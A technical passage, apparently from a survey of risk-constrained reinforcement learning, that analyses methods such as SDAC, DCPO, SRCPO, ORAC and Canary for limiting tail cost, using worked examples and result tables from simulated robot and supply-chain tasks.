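SDAC then applies the same constraint as TRC, m + kσ ≤ d. For policy B at ε = 0.1, the top quantile of a ten-quantile critic would give the correct CVaR of 200, but SDAC's m + kσ gives 125. The constraint fits the trust region method because surrogates exist for the mean and the mean square. The surrogate that SDAC inherits also omits the cost accumulated so far, and a better critic cannot fix this.

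Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the mean plus a multiple of the standard deviation is not a coherent risk measure. A coherent measure must never rate a policy as safer when its costs are higher. For a policy that costs 0 or 20 with equal probability, the measure equals 27.5 at ε = 0.1. If the lower cost rises from 0 to 10, the measure falls to 23.8, because the standard deviation halves. An agent can therefore move closer to satisfying the constraint by raising the cost of its good episodes. Setting ε = 1 removes this problem by giving the standard deviation no weight, but the constraint then no longer controls the tail.

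### Gradient integration for several limits

A walking robot may have to keep its balance, its height and the timing of its steps within limits at the same time. If no policy in the trust region meets all the limits, one option is to pick a violated constraint and reduce only that cost. This can push another cost over its limit. SDAC instead looks for the shortest step that makes progress on every violated constraint without breaking the others:

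minimise ½xᵀHx subject to gᵢ·x + cᵢ ≤ 0 for every constraint i

Here gᵢ is the gradient of constraint i, and cᵢ is the target reduction in its cost. For a violated constraint, cᵢ is the violation plus a small safety margin, capped at the largest reduction that one trust region step could achieve for that constraint alone. The cap stops constraints with large gradients from dominating. For a constraint with room to spare, cᵢ is negative, which allows its cost to rise a little. If the resulting step is too long for the trust region, the agent shortens it without changing its direction.

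The two-parameter example from CPO shows the difference. A step can have a length of at most 1, both limits are 25, and the extra safety margin is zero. The first cost is 40 with gradient (10, 0), and the second is 24 with gradient (−6, 8):

| Method | Step | First cost | Second cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reduce the first cost only | (−1, 0) | 30 | 30 |
| Gradient integration | (−0.85, −0.53) | 31.5 | 24.8 |

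Gradient integration lowers the first cost slightly less but keeps the second within its limit.

Kim and colleagues proved that these steps satisfy all constraints after a finite number of updates if the trust region is small enough. The proof assumes that every constraint is a smooth, convex function of the policy's parameters and that some policy meets all limits with a margin. Convexity is a strong assumption for a neural network. Without it, two violated constraints can have exactly opposite gradients, and then the problem above has no solution. The theorem also covers only the return to the safe set, and the agent keeps violating its limits until it gets there. In practice, the computation grows with the square of the number of constraints.

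### The SDAC tests

The first set of tests simulated two four-legged robots, Mini-Cheetah and Laikago, and the two-legged Cassie. Each robot had to follow speed commands under the three limits on balance, height and step timing. The baselines were off-policy TRC, CPO and WCSAC. On average, SDAC needed 1.93 times fewer steps to satisfy all constraints than the second-best baseline. The TRC paper reports the same figure for a different measure. SDAC also had the highest returns and the fewest violations on all three robots.

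All methods that could limit the tail ran with ε = 1 in these tests, so the result is evidence for SDAC's handling of several constraints but does not measure its control of tail risk. A separate comparison supports the same explanation, because gradient integration reached the limits faster and with steadier training curves than reducing one cost at a time.

The second set tested control of tail cost on the goal and button tasks in Safety Gym, with the point and car robots. The baselines were CPO, off-policy TRC, the quantile version of WCSAC and constrained variational policy optimisation (CVPO), which first finds an improved distribution over actions and then fits the policy to it. With ε = 0.25, SDAC met the limit on all four tasks and had 1.78 times fewer violations on average than the second-best method. SDAC earned the highest return on two tasks and WCSAC on the other two.

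With ε = 1, SDAC's costs settled almost exactly at the limit on three tasks and exceeded it on the car button task, so the stricter setting gave the agent a useful margin. WCSAC's costs barely changed between the two settings, which Kim and colleagues attribute to WCSAC averaging risk over states. They counted a violation whenever an episode's total cost exceeded the threshold, so this comparison, unlike TRC's table, does not depend on the Gaussian formula.

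### DCPO: reshaping the cost by confidence

*Distributional Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Supply Chain Optimization* (Sabal Bermúdez, del Rio Chanona and Tsay, 2023) introduces Distributional Constrained Policy Optimization (DCPO), which keeps CPO's limit on expected cost and uses the distributions predicted by its critics to set how cautious each update should be. The critics output probabilities for a fixed grid of values. To simplify training, the loss approximates this discrete distribution with a Gaussian.

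DCPO multiplies both the expected cost and the limit by 1 + z, so CPO's linear condition becomes

(1 + z)(J_C − d) + g_C·x ≤ 0

If the policy is over the limit, z is β times the predicted probability that the cost exceeds d. If it is within the limit, z is −β times the probability that the cost is below d, but never less than −0.15 in the experiments. Since 1 + z is always positive, the boundary between safe and unsafe policies does not change.

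The experiments used β = 100, which makes the rule much cruder than it looks. For a safe policy, any probability above 0.15% sets z to −0.15. The agent then treats its margin as 15% smaller, so a margin of 5 counts as 4.25. For a policy that is 1 over the limit, a probability of 50% sets z to 50, and the violation counts as 51. A single step is unlikely to remove a violation that large, so the agent takes a recovery step. CPO would keep pursuing reward after the same small violation.

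DCPO's "confidence" also describes how the cost varies between episodes, although the constraint is on the average cost. For policy B, the predicted probability that an episode's cost is below 25 is 90%, no matter how certain the agent is that the average is 20.

The test was a simulated supply chain in which the agent ordered stock at each stage of production. The cost was the number of times an order broke a limit on production capacity or inventory, and an episode could have at most 15 such violations on average. Sabal Bermúdez and colleagues trained each method ten times and tested the results over 30 episodes. Returns are relative to DCPO's average and costs to the limit:

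| Method | Return: mean (standard deviation) | Cost: mean (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| TRPO, no constraint | 2.12 (0.11) | 2.49 (0.20) |
| CPO | 1.50 (0.30) | 1.23 (0.07) |
| DCPO | 1.00 (0.08) | 0.95 (0.03) |
| Sauté with TRPO | 0.79 (0.23) | 0.76 (0.16) |

DCPO's average cost was 5% below the limit, while CPO's was 23% above it. DCPO's results also varied less, with a standard deviation 52.1% lower than CPO's for cost and 74.8% lower for return. However, DCPO's return was a third lower than CPO's. Sauté, which aims to keep every episode within the limit, stayed further below the limit than DCPO and had a lower return.

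Without the reshaping, the method learned faster than CPO but ended at similar costs and returns. The safety gain therefore came from the reshaping. Sabal Bermúdez and colleagues did not test a simpler rule that takes a recovery step after every violation, which might have achieved much of the same gain.

The DCPO paper claims reliable constraint satisfaction "by the end of training", which is a weaker claim than safety throughout learning. Even after training, some of DCPO's test episodes exceeded the limit, though all of CPO's did. The paper leaves to future work the use of the learned distributions to enforce constraints directly during training.

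## Spectral risk constraints, memory and exploration

TRC and SDAC mispredict tail cost because their surrogates leave out the cost already incurred in an episode. Better prediction would not be enough, because the best action under a limit on tail cost can also depend on past cost, and their policies choose actions using only the current state.

### Why a tail limit needs memory

Suppose a delivery robot makes a two-step trip, without discounting. The first step costs 0 with probability 0.8 and 20 with probability 0.2, whatever the robot does. The robot then reaches a doorway, where it can go fast, for a reward of 1 and a cost of 10, or slowly, for no reward and no cost. The CVaR of the total cost at ε = 0.2 must not exceed 20.

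| Policy at the doorway | Expected reward | CVaR at ε = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Always slow | 0 | 20 |
| Fast half the time | 0.5 | 25 |
| Always fast | 1 | 30 |
| Fast only if the first step cost 0 | 0.8 | 20 |

A policy that observes only the doorway can never go fast, because some of its fast steps would fall in the episodes that already have the highest cost. A policy that remembers the first step earns 0.8 at the same risk. Memory would not bring this gain under a limit on expected cost, because a cost of 10 adds the same amount to the mean whatever came before it.

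### Choosing by CVaR afresh at each step

The mean cost from a state can be computed from the mean costs of the next states, and every ordinary critic relies on this recursion. CVaR has no such recursion. For example, at ε = 0.2, a state with a certain cost of 100 and a state with a 20% chance of that cost both have a CVaR of 100. If an episode reaches the first state half the time and otherwise costs nothing, its CVaR is 100. If the second state replaces the first, the episode's CVaR is 50.

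An agent that recalculates CVaR at each step can therefore abandon a good plan. Suppose 70% of trips end at once without cost, and the other 30% lead to a blocked corridor. There the robot can take a detour at a certain cost of 90, or push through, which costs 100 with probability 0.3 and nothing otherwise. At ε = 0.2 the two choices compare as follows:

| Choice in the corridor | CVaR seen from the corridor | CVaR seen from the start |
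|---|---|---|
| Detour | 90 | 90 |
| Push through | 100 | 45 |

At the start, the best plan is to push through if the corridor is blocked. Once the robot reaches the blocked corridor, a new CVaR calculation favours the detour, even though the plan already accounted for everything the robot has learned. Economists and control theorists call this time inconsistency. The worst fifth of outcomes from the blocked corridor make up only 6% of all trips, so the robot now guards against a much rarer event than the user asked it to.

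*Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Risk-Sensitive Policies* (Lim and Malik, 2022) uses an example of this form to show that a common method can fail. The method trains a distributional critic and picks the action with the best CVaR in every state. It fails here even though the best policy needs no memory. The critic's distributions can be perfectly accurate, but the agent uses them to optimise the CVaR of the return from each state instead of the return over the whole episode.

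One way to restore consistency is to change the objective to the CVaR of the next step's CVaR, and so on to the end of the episode. This nested, or dynamic, CVaR can be computed recursively, but it is not the CVaR of the episode's total cost. It can be too high. For pushing through, the nested value from the start is 100, while the true CVaR is 45. It can also be too low. If each of two steps has a 10% chance of a collision that costs 100 and ends the episode, the nested value at ε = 0.2 is 75, while the true CVaR is 95. Lim and Malik proved that the common recipe does not in general find the best policy for either version.

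They also measured the effect in a chain of three decisions between a steady reward and a higher but noisier one. Noise from several steps partly cancels out, so the noisier reward was the better choice throughout for ε above about 0.63. The common recipe evaluates the last step on its own and switches to the steady reward for any ε below about 0.83. Across three training runs on the Atari game Asterix, with ε = 0.25, the recipe had a lower mean score and a lower CVaR than an agent that ignored risk.

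### Adding the cost so far to the state

The remedy starts from another formula for CVaR:

CVaR(ε) = min over b of { b + (1/ε) · E[ max(0, C − b) ] }

The minimum lies at b = VaR. Once b is fixed, only an expectation is left, and Bäuerle and Ott showed in 2011 that the recursion works again if the state includes how much of b remains. This remaining budget z starts at b, and a step with cost c changes it to (z − c)/γ.

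With b = 20, the robot at the doorway has a budget of 20 after a first step with no cost, so going fast causes no excess. After a costly first step the budget is 0, and going fast causes an excess of 10. In the corridor example the best threshold is b = 0. Pushing through then has an expected excess of 30, compared with 90 for the detour, so the robot keeps to its plan.

The remaining budget also changes which risks are worth taking. Suppose an agent must choose between a certain cost of 15 and a 10% chance of a cost of 30. If 20 of the budget remains, the certain cost stays within it and the gamble exceeds it by 1 on average, so the agent accepts the certain cost. Once the budget is used up, all further cost is excess, so the agent prefers the gamble, which has a mean cost of 3.

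Other safety methods use the same technique. *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026) counts Sauté RL as one of them because Sauté RL adds the remaining safety budget to the state. Canary tracks accumulated cost to limit the chance of exceeding a cost limit.

### The price of the larger state

The budget is a continuous number, so adding it to the state gives even a ten-state task infinitely many states. Lim and Malik point out that an agent may need to experience the same transition many times with different budgets. Their algorithm tracks the budget when it picks actions but keeps a single cost distribution for each state and action. This is exact only in special cases, such as when there is a unique best policy and it doesn't depend on the budget. They left open whether the algorithm converges.

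*Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity* (Muni, Taboga and colleagues, 2026) describes two further problems with the 2011 version. First, the agent gets a learning signal only at the end of the episode, when the total excess is known. Second, because earlier steps carry no signal, each update multiplies any bounded starting estimate by γ, and repeated updates shrink it to zero, which gives the agent no information. The updates converge to the right answer only from a narrow class of unbounded functions, and it is hard to confine a neural network to that class.

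Their solution penalises each step by the amount it adds to the excess over the budget. With a budget of 20 and no discounting, a first step with a cost of 15 incurs no penalty, and a second step with a cost of 10 incurs a penalty of 5. The total penalty is unchanged, but the agent receives it earlier, and the updates converge from any bounded starting point. The agent still needs a grid of budget values, and a coarser grid gives a larger error.

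Some methods track the current risk level instead of the cost, so that ε = 0.2 at the start corresponds to some other tail fraction in the corridor. *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* (Hau, Delage and colleagues, 2023) proved that popular methods of this kind are suboptimal for CVaR however finely they divide the risk levels, although a version for VaR does work. *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions* (2025) gives a small example in which starting levels of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 all lead to a level of 0.5 in the same state, but each requires a different action there.

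*Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (Lee, Pougkakiotis et al., 2025) avoids the larger state by limiting the tail of the cost per step instead of the cost per episode. Standard algorithms such as PPO can then solve the problem with a modified reward. But without discounting, a per-step limit doesn't distinguish between 10 costly steps in every 100-step episode and 100 costly steps in one episode out of ten with none in the others, because a tenth of all steps are costly in both cases.

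### Spectral risk measures and their dual form

Spectral-risk-constrained policy optimization (SRCPO), which Kim and colleagues introduced in 2024, builds the accumulated cost into a constrained method. It covers all spectral risk measures, which have the form

R(C) = ∫ F⁻¹(u) · ψ(u) du, for u from 0 to 1

The spectrum ψ is a weight that is never negative, never falls as u rises, and integrates to 1. For CVaR it is 0 up to u = 1 − ε and 1/ε beyond, so all episodes in the tail count equally. Another choice in the paper, called Pow, rises smoothly towards the worst outcomes. At ε = 0.25 it is 4u³. The table compares policy B from the earlier examples with a policy that costs 80 in a quarter of episodes:

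| Policy | CVaR at ε = 0.25 | Pow at ε = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| 200 in 10% of episodes | 80 | 69 |
| 80 in 25% of episodes | 80 | 55 |

CVaR rates the two as equally risky, and Pow rates policy B as riskier because its worst episodes are worse.

Every spectral risk measure has a dual form like the CVaR formula above:

R(C) = min over g of { E[g(C)] + a constant that depends on g }

where g is an increasing convex function. For CVaR, g(C) is max(0, C − b)/ε and the constant is b. For other measures, Kim and colleagues replace ψ with a staircase of M levels. The function g then consists of straight pieces that meet at M − 1 thresholds, and these thresholds are the dual variables.

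Approximating the spectrum with a staircase changes the risk by at most C_max·ψ(1)/((1−γ)M), where C_max is the largest cost of a single step. This bound is loose. With γ = 0.99, costs of up to 1, Pow at ε = 0.25 and the M = 5 levels used in the experiments, it equals 80, while the cost return can be at most 100. CVaR has no such error because its spectrum is already a staircase.

### SRCPO's inner and outer problems

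The inner problem keeps the thresholds fixed and looks for the best policy that meets

E[g(C)] + constant ≤ d

The state includes the accumulated cost and the current discount γᵗ. A risk advantage measures how much an action raises the expected value of g for the whole episode, including the cost already accumulated. Kim and colleagues proved that the difference between two policies' risks exactly equals the average risk advantage along the new policy's episodes, divided by 1 − γ. This is the tail-risk version of CPO's performance difference identity. It accounts for past cost, unlike TRC's surrogate, and covers decisions in every state, unlike SDPO's gradient.

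With ζ for the learning rate and Rᵢ for the risk of cost i, each update follows the natural gradient (the gradient multiplied by H⁻¹, as in TRPO) of

J − ζ·Σλᵢ·Rᵢ if all limits hold, and ζ·ν·J − Σλᵢ·Rᵢ if any limit fails

The weights λᵢ and ν must stay bounded. After a violation, the λᵢ apply only to the violated limits and sum to 1. As ζ shrinks, the agent focuses almost entirely on reward while it is safe and on reducing risk when it is not. In the experiments ν was 0, so the update after a violation was a recovery step.

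The outer problem is to find the thresholds that allow the most reward. The doorway example shows why following a gradient may not work:

| Threshold b | Best reward among policies that pass |
|---|---|
| Below 10 | 0 |
| 10 to 20 | 0.8 |
| Above 20 | No policy passes |

Changing b slightly from 5 in either direction does not change the reward. SRCPO therefore learns a probability distribution over thresholds, called the sampler. For each episode, a set of thresholds is drawn from the sampler and given as input to a single policy network. The sampler raises the probability of thresholds that score well, where the score is the return minus a penalty for any excess risk.

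Trying poor thresholds need not be unsafe. The true risk is the minimum over all thresholds, so a poor choice overstates it. If the agent's estimates are exact, a policy that passes the inner constraint for even one threshold b also meets the limit on the true risk.

### What the convergence theorems cover

For fixed thresholds, Kim and colleagues proved that the policy converges to the best safe one. The theorem requires:

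- finitely many actions and augmented states, including the values of the accumulated cost
- a softmax policy with a separate parameter for each state and action, and exact gradients
- a policy that meets every limit with some margin
- learning rates whose sum is infinite and whose squares have a finite sum, such as 1/t at update t

A second theorem shows that the sampler converges to the best thresholds if the set of candidates is finite. The two theorems together make SRCPO, as far as its developers know, the first method proven to reach the global optimum under a risk constraint.

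Neither theorem guarantees that the policies used during learning are safe. The first proof shows only that, among the updates at which all limits hold, returns come arbitrarily close to the optimum infinitely often. Unsafe policies may keep appearing in between. An inequality in the proof limits their violations to a finite sum when each is weighted by its learning rate. With a learning rate of 1/t, a violation of 1 at updates 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on would satisfy this inequality, but cost regret, which weights every update equally, would grow without limit.

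The paper also gives a rate of convergence, for a variant that tolerates small violations. Averaged over the updates within this tolerance, the loss in return is at most

(2D + 20K²) / ( (1−γ)^2.5 · √T )

after T updates, where D measures the distance from the first policy to the best one and K is at least 1. At γ = 0.99, reducing this bound to 1 takes at least 4 trillion updates. The tolerance has the same size as the bound, so the accompanying limit on violations holds simply because the average leaves out the worse updates.

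### SRCPO in continuous control

When Kim and colleagues tested SDPO, SRCPO earned the highest reward within the CVaR limits. On the navigation tasks, the limit was an average cost of 0.025 per step, or 2.5 in discounted terms. SRCPO took 9.9 hours to train on the point goal task, compared with 6.8 for SDPO and 14.3 for WCSAC.

Kim and colleagues removed the accumulated cost from SRCPO's policy and critic networks to make the comparison fairer, so the version they tested lacks the memory on which the theory depends. Its good results may come from the dual form, the sampler or the update rule, but they are not evidence that memory helps.

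A separate test with 500 episodes per policy compared risk measures on the point goal task. Stricter settings lowered both cost and reward. Among policies with similar average costs, those trained with CVaR had the widest gap between the median and the 99th percentile of cost. This is expected, since CVaR weights the whole tail equally.

McCarthy, Marinescu and colleagues (2025), in *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, provide numbers for the dual form by itself. They compared the original WCSAC, which averages the critic's tail quantiles, with a version that uses SRCPO's dual form and learned thresholds. The limit was a CVaR of 10 at ε = 0.5, with five runs per task:

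| Task | Tail quantiles: reward / CVaR | Dual form: reward / CVaR |
|---|---|---|
| PointGoal | 34.9 / 14.3 | 33.9 / 9.0 |
| PointButton | 16.2 / 25.8 | 14.6 / 13.0 |

The dual form earned slightly less reward but had a much lighter cost tail, though it still exceeded the limit on PointButton. In a simple maze, the agent never found the right route using the dual form.

### A closed-form update for the thresholds

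*Risk-sensitive Actor-Critic with Static Spectral Risk Measures* (Moghimi and Ku, 2025) solves the same two-level problem without a sampler. Its agent maximises a spectral risk measure of the reward and has no cost limit, so the method would need a cost constraint before it could replace SRCPO. The agent's state includes the accumulated reward and the current discount.

For a given policy, the best thresholds are quantiles of its return distribution, which a distributional critic already estimates. The agent takes these thresholds from the critic, improves the policy for them, and repeats. Moghimi and Ku proved that the risk-adjusted return never falls between rounds if the agent solves each step exactly.

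This is weaker than reaching the best policy. In the corridor example, suppose the robot begins with the detour, whose VaR at ε = 0.2 is 90. The threshold b is then 90, so the detour scores 90 and pushing through scores 94.5. The robot therefore keeps the detour and never finds the plan with a CVaR of 45. SRCPO's sampler could find that plan by trying b = 0.

The method did well in tests on three simulated robots with random penalties. The objective put a weight of 0.2 on the mean and 0.8 on the CVaR at ε = 0.2. Each cell gives the mean and then the CVaR of the return over five runs, on a scale where an expert policy scores 100:

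| Robot | TD3, whole-episode risk | TD3, no risk measure | DSAC, risk at each step |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 98 / 93 | 82 / 76 | 79 / 70 |
| Hopper | 101 / 99 | 100 / 95 | 54 / 47 |
| Walker2D | 97 / 94 | 82 / 67 | 80 / 27 |

TD3 and DSAC are different learning algorithms, so the last column does not isolate the effect of applying the risk measure at each step. A trading task is a cleaner test because both versions used TD3. In that task, applying the risk measure at each step led to more cautious policies with lower average returns.

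### Optimistic exploration

Even a correct risk constraint can stop an agent from learning. If the critic overestimates the tail cost of an unfamiliar route, the agent avoids the route, collects no data there and never corrects the estimate.

McCarthy and colleagues demonstrated this in a maze with two routes to a goal. The short route usually costs 2, but it costs 20 when a guard is present, which happens in 10% or 15% of episodes. The long route always costs 4. With a limit of 5 on the CVaR at ε = 0.05, only the long route is acceptable, but WCSAC often took neither route.

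Optimistic risk-averse actor-critic (ORAC) keeps WCSAC's learning rule but changes how the agent collects data. It trains several critics and treats their disagreement as a sign of unfamiliarity. It estimates reward as the critics' mean plus a multiple of their standard deviation. It estimates each cost quantile as the mean minus a multiple of the standard deviation, then computes the CVaR from these lowered quantiles. If five critics estimate the tail cost at 4, 5, 6, 7 and 8, their mean of 6 is over the limit of 5, but the optimistic estimate with a multiple of 1 is 4.6, which is under it.

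The agent then shifts its usual action in the direction that most improves

(optimistic reward) − λ̄ · (optimistic tail cost), with λ̄ = max( 0, λ − (d − optimistic tail cost) )

Here λ is WCSAC's current multiplier. If λ = 1, an optimistic cost of 4.6 reduces the weight to 0.6, and a cost of 7 raises it to 3. Over ten runs per setting, the maze results were:

| Chance of a guard | WCSAC found the long route | ORAC found the long route |
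|---|---|---|
| 15% | 60% | 100% |
| 10% | 30% | 80% |

A Lagrangian method that limits expected cost always chose the short route. With only ten runs, chance could explain either gap alone but is unlikely to explain both. McCarthy and colleagues had also placed a small bonus on the way to the long route, because agents in early trials rarely explored that route.

The gains were smaller elsewhere. In Safety Gymnasium, with a CVaR limit of 10, each cell gives the reward and then the CVaR at the ε used in training:

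| Task | WCSAC | ORAC |
|---|---|---|
| PointGoal, ε = 0.5 | 33.8 / 8.7 | 34.2 / 8.9 |
| PointGoal, ε = 0.25 | 32.1 / 10.6 | 32.8 / 10.0 |
| PointButton, ε = 0.5 | 14.2 / 11.9 | 13.9 / 9.6 |
| PointButton, ε = 0.25 | 10.1 / 11.4 | 11.2 / 12.7 |

Most of these differences are within the spread between runs. The clearest difference is on PointButton at ε = 0.5, where only ORAC met the limit, and only with a cost multiple of 1. Its CVaR was 14.3 with a multiple of 0.5 and 10.3 with a multiple of 1.5. In a simulated building with power cuts, ORAC earned about 8% more reward than WCSAC, and both met the limit.

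The same optimism makes early training riskier. The critics' estimates differ in every unfamiliar region, harmless or dangerous, so lowering the cost estimate draws the agent towards both. The shift in the action is also largest at the start of training, when the critics' estimates are least reliable, and shrinks steadily to zero by the end. Under the paper's formula and settings, it starts at four standard deviations of the policy's normal randomness, which leads to actions the learned policy would almost never take.

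Early in training on PointGoal, ORAC had lower evaluation costs than WCSAC, but these figures exclude the costs incurred during exploration. McCarthy and colleagues state that ORAC is meant to produce a safe policy at deployment and does not guarantee safe exploration. CSTRL checks a pessimistic cost bound before it runs an optimistic policy, but ORAC does not.

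## Canary and the probability of exceeding a cost limit

A CVaR limit depends on how costly the worst episodes are, but sometimes only their number matters. A robot that drains its battery stops where it is, whether it was one unit short or fifty. Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization (Canary), which Tangri and Calliess introduced in 2026, is meant for such cases. It addresses the problem

maximise J(π) subject to P(C > d) ≤ ε

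The constraint is equivalent to requiring the VaR at ε to be at most d. If ε is small, violations are rare and the agent has little data about them. Canary therefore limits a combination of the mean and variance of cost instead of estimating the probability. This limit keeps the probability below ε for any cost distribution.

### Learning from rare violations

The most direct approach replaces an episode's cost with a signal that is 1 if the cost exceeds d and 0 otherwise. This signal's expected value is the probability of a violation, so CPO can hold it below ε like any other expected cost.

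Suppose ε = 0.02 and a policy exceeds the cost limit d in 1% of episodes. About 37% of batches of 100 episodes contain no violations, so they give the agent no information about which actions lead to one. Another 8% contain three or more, so the policy appears to exceed ε even though it is safe. *Quantile Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Jung, Cho and colleagues) also limits the probability of exceeding d, using a quantile of the cost, but its method aims to meet that limit after training, not throughout it.

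A CVaR estimate uses the size of each excess, but only from the fraction ε of episodes in the batch whose cost is above the VaR. Tangri and Calliess compare the estimates by their relative variance, which is the variance of an estimate divided by the square of the true value. At a relative variance of 1, the typical error is as large as the true value.

For a gradient estimated from N episodes, let q be the probability that an episode contributes anything. Let u be the average contribution of the episodes that do contribute, and w the average squared length of their contributions. The true gradient is then qu, and

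relative variance = w/(qN‖u‖²) − 1/N ≥ (1 − q)/(qN)

The inequality holds because w can't be smaller than ‖u‖². The noise therefore depends mainly on qN, the expected number of contributing episodes. The table gives this number for a batch of 1,000, with ε = 0.02, a violation probability of 1% and some cost in every episode:

| Estimate | Episodes that contribute | Expected number | Lowest possible relative variance |
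|---|---|---|---|
| Violation signal | Cost above d | 10 | 0.099 |
| CVaR | Cost above VaR | 20 | 0.049 |
| Mean and mean square | Any cost above 0 | 1,000 | Below 0.001 |

With 30 episodes instead of 1,000, the lowest possible value for the violation signal is 3.3, and noise obscures the gradient. An abstract on Mila's page for Yudong Luo also attributes the inefficiency of CVaR policy gradients to the many sampled episodes they ignore, and proposes adding an expected quantile term that learns from all the data. *Extreme Value Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* instead fits a model from extreme value theory to the tail, and reports lower variance than with quantile regression.

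The CVaR gradient is always noisy at small ε, but the CVaR itself may not be. If costs are spread evenly between 0 and 100, the VaR at ε = 0.02 is 98 and the CVaR is 99. The average excess over the VaR contributes only 1, so a large relative error in it hardly changes the CVaR. The agent could therefore check a CVaR limit quite accurately but still lack a reliable gradient for changing its policy to meet that limit.

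The advantage of the mean and mean square depends on costs being dense, meaning that far more than a fraction ε of episodes incur some cost. This is true of energy use but often not of collisions. Policy B from the earlier examples incurs a cost of 200 in one episode out of ten and nothing in the rest. Its cost isn't dense at ε = 0.1, so the CVaR, the mean and the mean square all depend on the same tenth of the episodes.

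The theorem also assumes that w/‖u‖² stays bounded as ε shrinks, and that the contributions of the mean and the mean square don't nearly cancel. The first assumption can fail even when every episode has a cost. If 98% of episodes have about the same cost and the other 2% differ, the 98% add noise to the gradient but little information about how to prevent the 2%.

### Cantelli's inequality as a substitute

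Cantelli's inequality bounds the probability that a random quantity exceeds its mean by a given amount. For a cost return with mean m and standard deviation σ, and any x > 0,

P(C ≥ m + x) ≤ σ²/(σ² + x²)

The formula follows from Markov's inequality. For any b ≥ 0, an episode with C ≥ m + x also has (C − m + b)² ≥ (x + b)². The left-hand side has mean σ² + b², so the probability that C ≥ m + x is at most (σ² + b²)/(x + b)². Choosing b = σ²/x minimises this bound and gives the formula.

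Setting x = d − m and requiring the right-hand side to be at most ε gives Canary's constraint:

(1/ε − 1)·σ² ≤ (d − m)²

With d = 100, ε = 0.02 and a mean of 30, the left-hand side is 49σ² and the right-hand side is 4,900, so the standard deviation can be at most 10. If the costs were known to be Gaussian, it could be as high as about 34.

A second constraint, m ≤ d, is also needed because squaring d − m removes its sign. A policy with a mean cost of 170 and a standard deviation of 10 also satisfies the inequality above, but at least 98% of its episodes exceed the limit of 100.

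Taken together, the two constraints are equivalent to

m + σ·√(1/ε − 1) ≤ d

The left-hand side is also the upper bound on CVaR from the discussion of TRC, which holds for any cost distribution. Every policy that meets Canary's constraint therefore has a CVaR of at most d as well, so Canary is stricter than an exact CVaR limit at the same d and ε. The requirement becomes severe as ε shrinks. With a mean of 30 and a limit of 100, the highest permitted standard deviations are:

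| ε | Cantelli | Gaussian |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 23.3 | 54.6 |
| 0.02 | 10.0 | 34.1 |
| 0.01 | 7.0 | 30.1 |
| 0.001 | 2.2 | 22.7 |

No smaller margin would be safe for every distribution. A policy that costs 100 in 2% of episodes and about 28.6 in the rest has a mean of 30 and a standard deviation of 10, so it reaches the bound exactly. But for most distributions the margin is far larger than necessary. A Gaussian cost with a mean of 30 and a standard deviation of 20 exceeds 100 in only about 0.02% of episodes, yet Canary rejects it at ε = 0.02. Canary would also reject policy B for any limit below 440, although B never costs more than 200.

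In return, the agent can learn from episodes that stay within the cost limit. If the limit is 100 and some episodes cost 10 and others 90, the agent can detect that the cost varies too much before any episode exceeds the limit, whereas a violation signal would be zero for all of these episodes.

This doesn't help with the policy whose episodes cost either 28.6 or 100. Cantelli's inequality holds for every distribution, but only with the true mean and variance. More than half of all batches of 30 episodes contain only the lower cost. In those batches the measured variance is zero, so the policy appears perfectly safe.

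Like SDAC's constraint, this one can also push up the cost of low-cost episodes, because doing so reduces the variance. With a mean cost of 30, d = 100 and ε = 0.02, its gradient favours raising the cost of any episode below about 28.6.

### The squared cost as a per-step cost

To predict how an update will change the variance, Canary needs surrogates for the mean cost J_C and the mean squared cost J_S. TRC mispredicts J_S because it leaves out the cost already incurred. Canary includes it by splitting the squared cost into steps:

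C² = Σ γᵗ·( γᵗcₜ² + 2cₜyₜ )

Here yₜ is the discounted cost accumulated before step t. When the sum of costs is squared, the product of the costs at each pair of steps appears twice, and the formula assigns both copies to the later step. Canary adds yₜ and γᵗ to the state, so the new cost depends only on the current state and action. Ordinary critics and CPO's surrogate can then be used for J_S too.

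The shortcut example from the discussion of TRC shows the improvement. The robot incurs a cost of 10 at the first step, and another 10 at the second if it takes the shortcut. Without discounting, the first step contributes 100 to the squared cost, and the shortcut contributes 100 + 2 × 10 × 10 = 300. Raising the shortcut's probability from 0.10 to 0.11 therefore raises the predicted mean square from 130 to 133, the correct value, whereas TRC predicts 131.

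The variance also contains J_C², which no per-step cost can represent because it multiplies the average costs of two independent episodes. Canary moves this term to the other side of the constraint:

(1/ε − 1)·J_S + 2d·J_C ≤ J_C²/ε + d²

It then replaces J_S and J_C with their surrogates, and J_C² with the square of the surrogate for J_C.

In practice the agent measures J_C and J_S from a batch, and on average this makes a policy look safer than it is. Write G for the amount by which the Cantelli constraint fails:

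G = (1/ε − 1)·σ² − (d − J_C)²

A policy with G ≤ 0 meets the constraint. The estimate of G from N episodes is too low by σ²/(εN) on average. For σ = 10 and ε = 0.02, this error is 2,500 with two episodes and 250 with 20, which is small compared with the 4,900 on the right-hand side of the constraint.

### The update and its three tiers

Canary uses CPO's trust region update with two constraints instead of one. With g_G for the gradient of G and v = J_C − d, the agent solves

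maximise g_R·x subject to G + g_G·x ≤ 0, v + g_C·x ≤ 0 and ½xᵀHx ≤ δ

The solution is a combination of H⁻¹g_R, H⁻¹g_G and H⁻¹g_C, which the agent finds with three runs of the conjugate gradient method. The agent then computes the best step for each of four cases (neither constraint binds, either one binds alone, or both bind) and keeps the permitted step with the highest predicted return.

If no step in the trust region satisfies both constraints, the agent has to recover. It can't simply reduce G, because G also falls when a mean that is already over the limit rises further. With σ = 10, d = 100 and ε = 0.02, G is 4,800 at a mean of 110 and 0 at a mean of 170. Canary therefore chooses among three tiers:

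1. If one step can satisfy both constraints, the agent maximises return subject to both.
2. If one step can bring the mean within the limit but cannot meet the Cantelli constraint, the agent ignores reward and reduces G as far as possible while keeping the predicted mean at or below d.
3. If even the mean is out of reach, the agent only lowers the mean.

Suppose that one update can lower the mean by at most 5 and the standard deviation by at most 1. With d = 100 and ε = 0.02, three policies would lead to these updates:

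| Mean | Standard deviation | Update |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 8 | Maximise return within both constraints |
| 60 | 15 | Reduce G |
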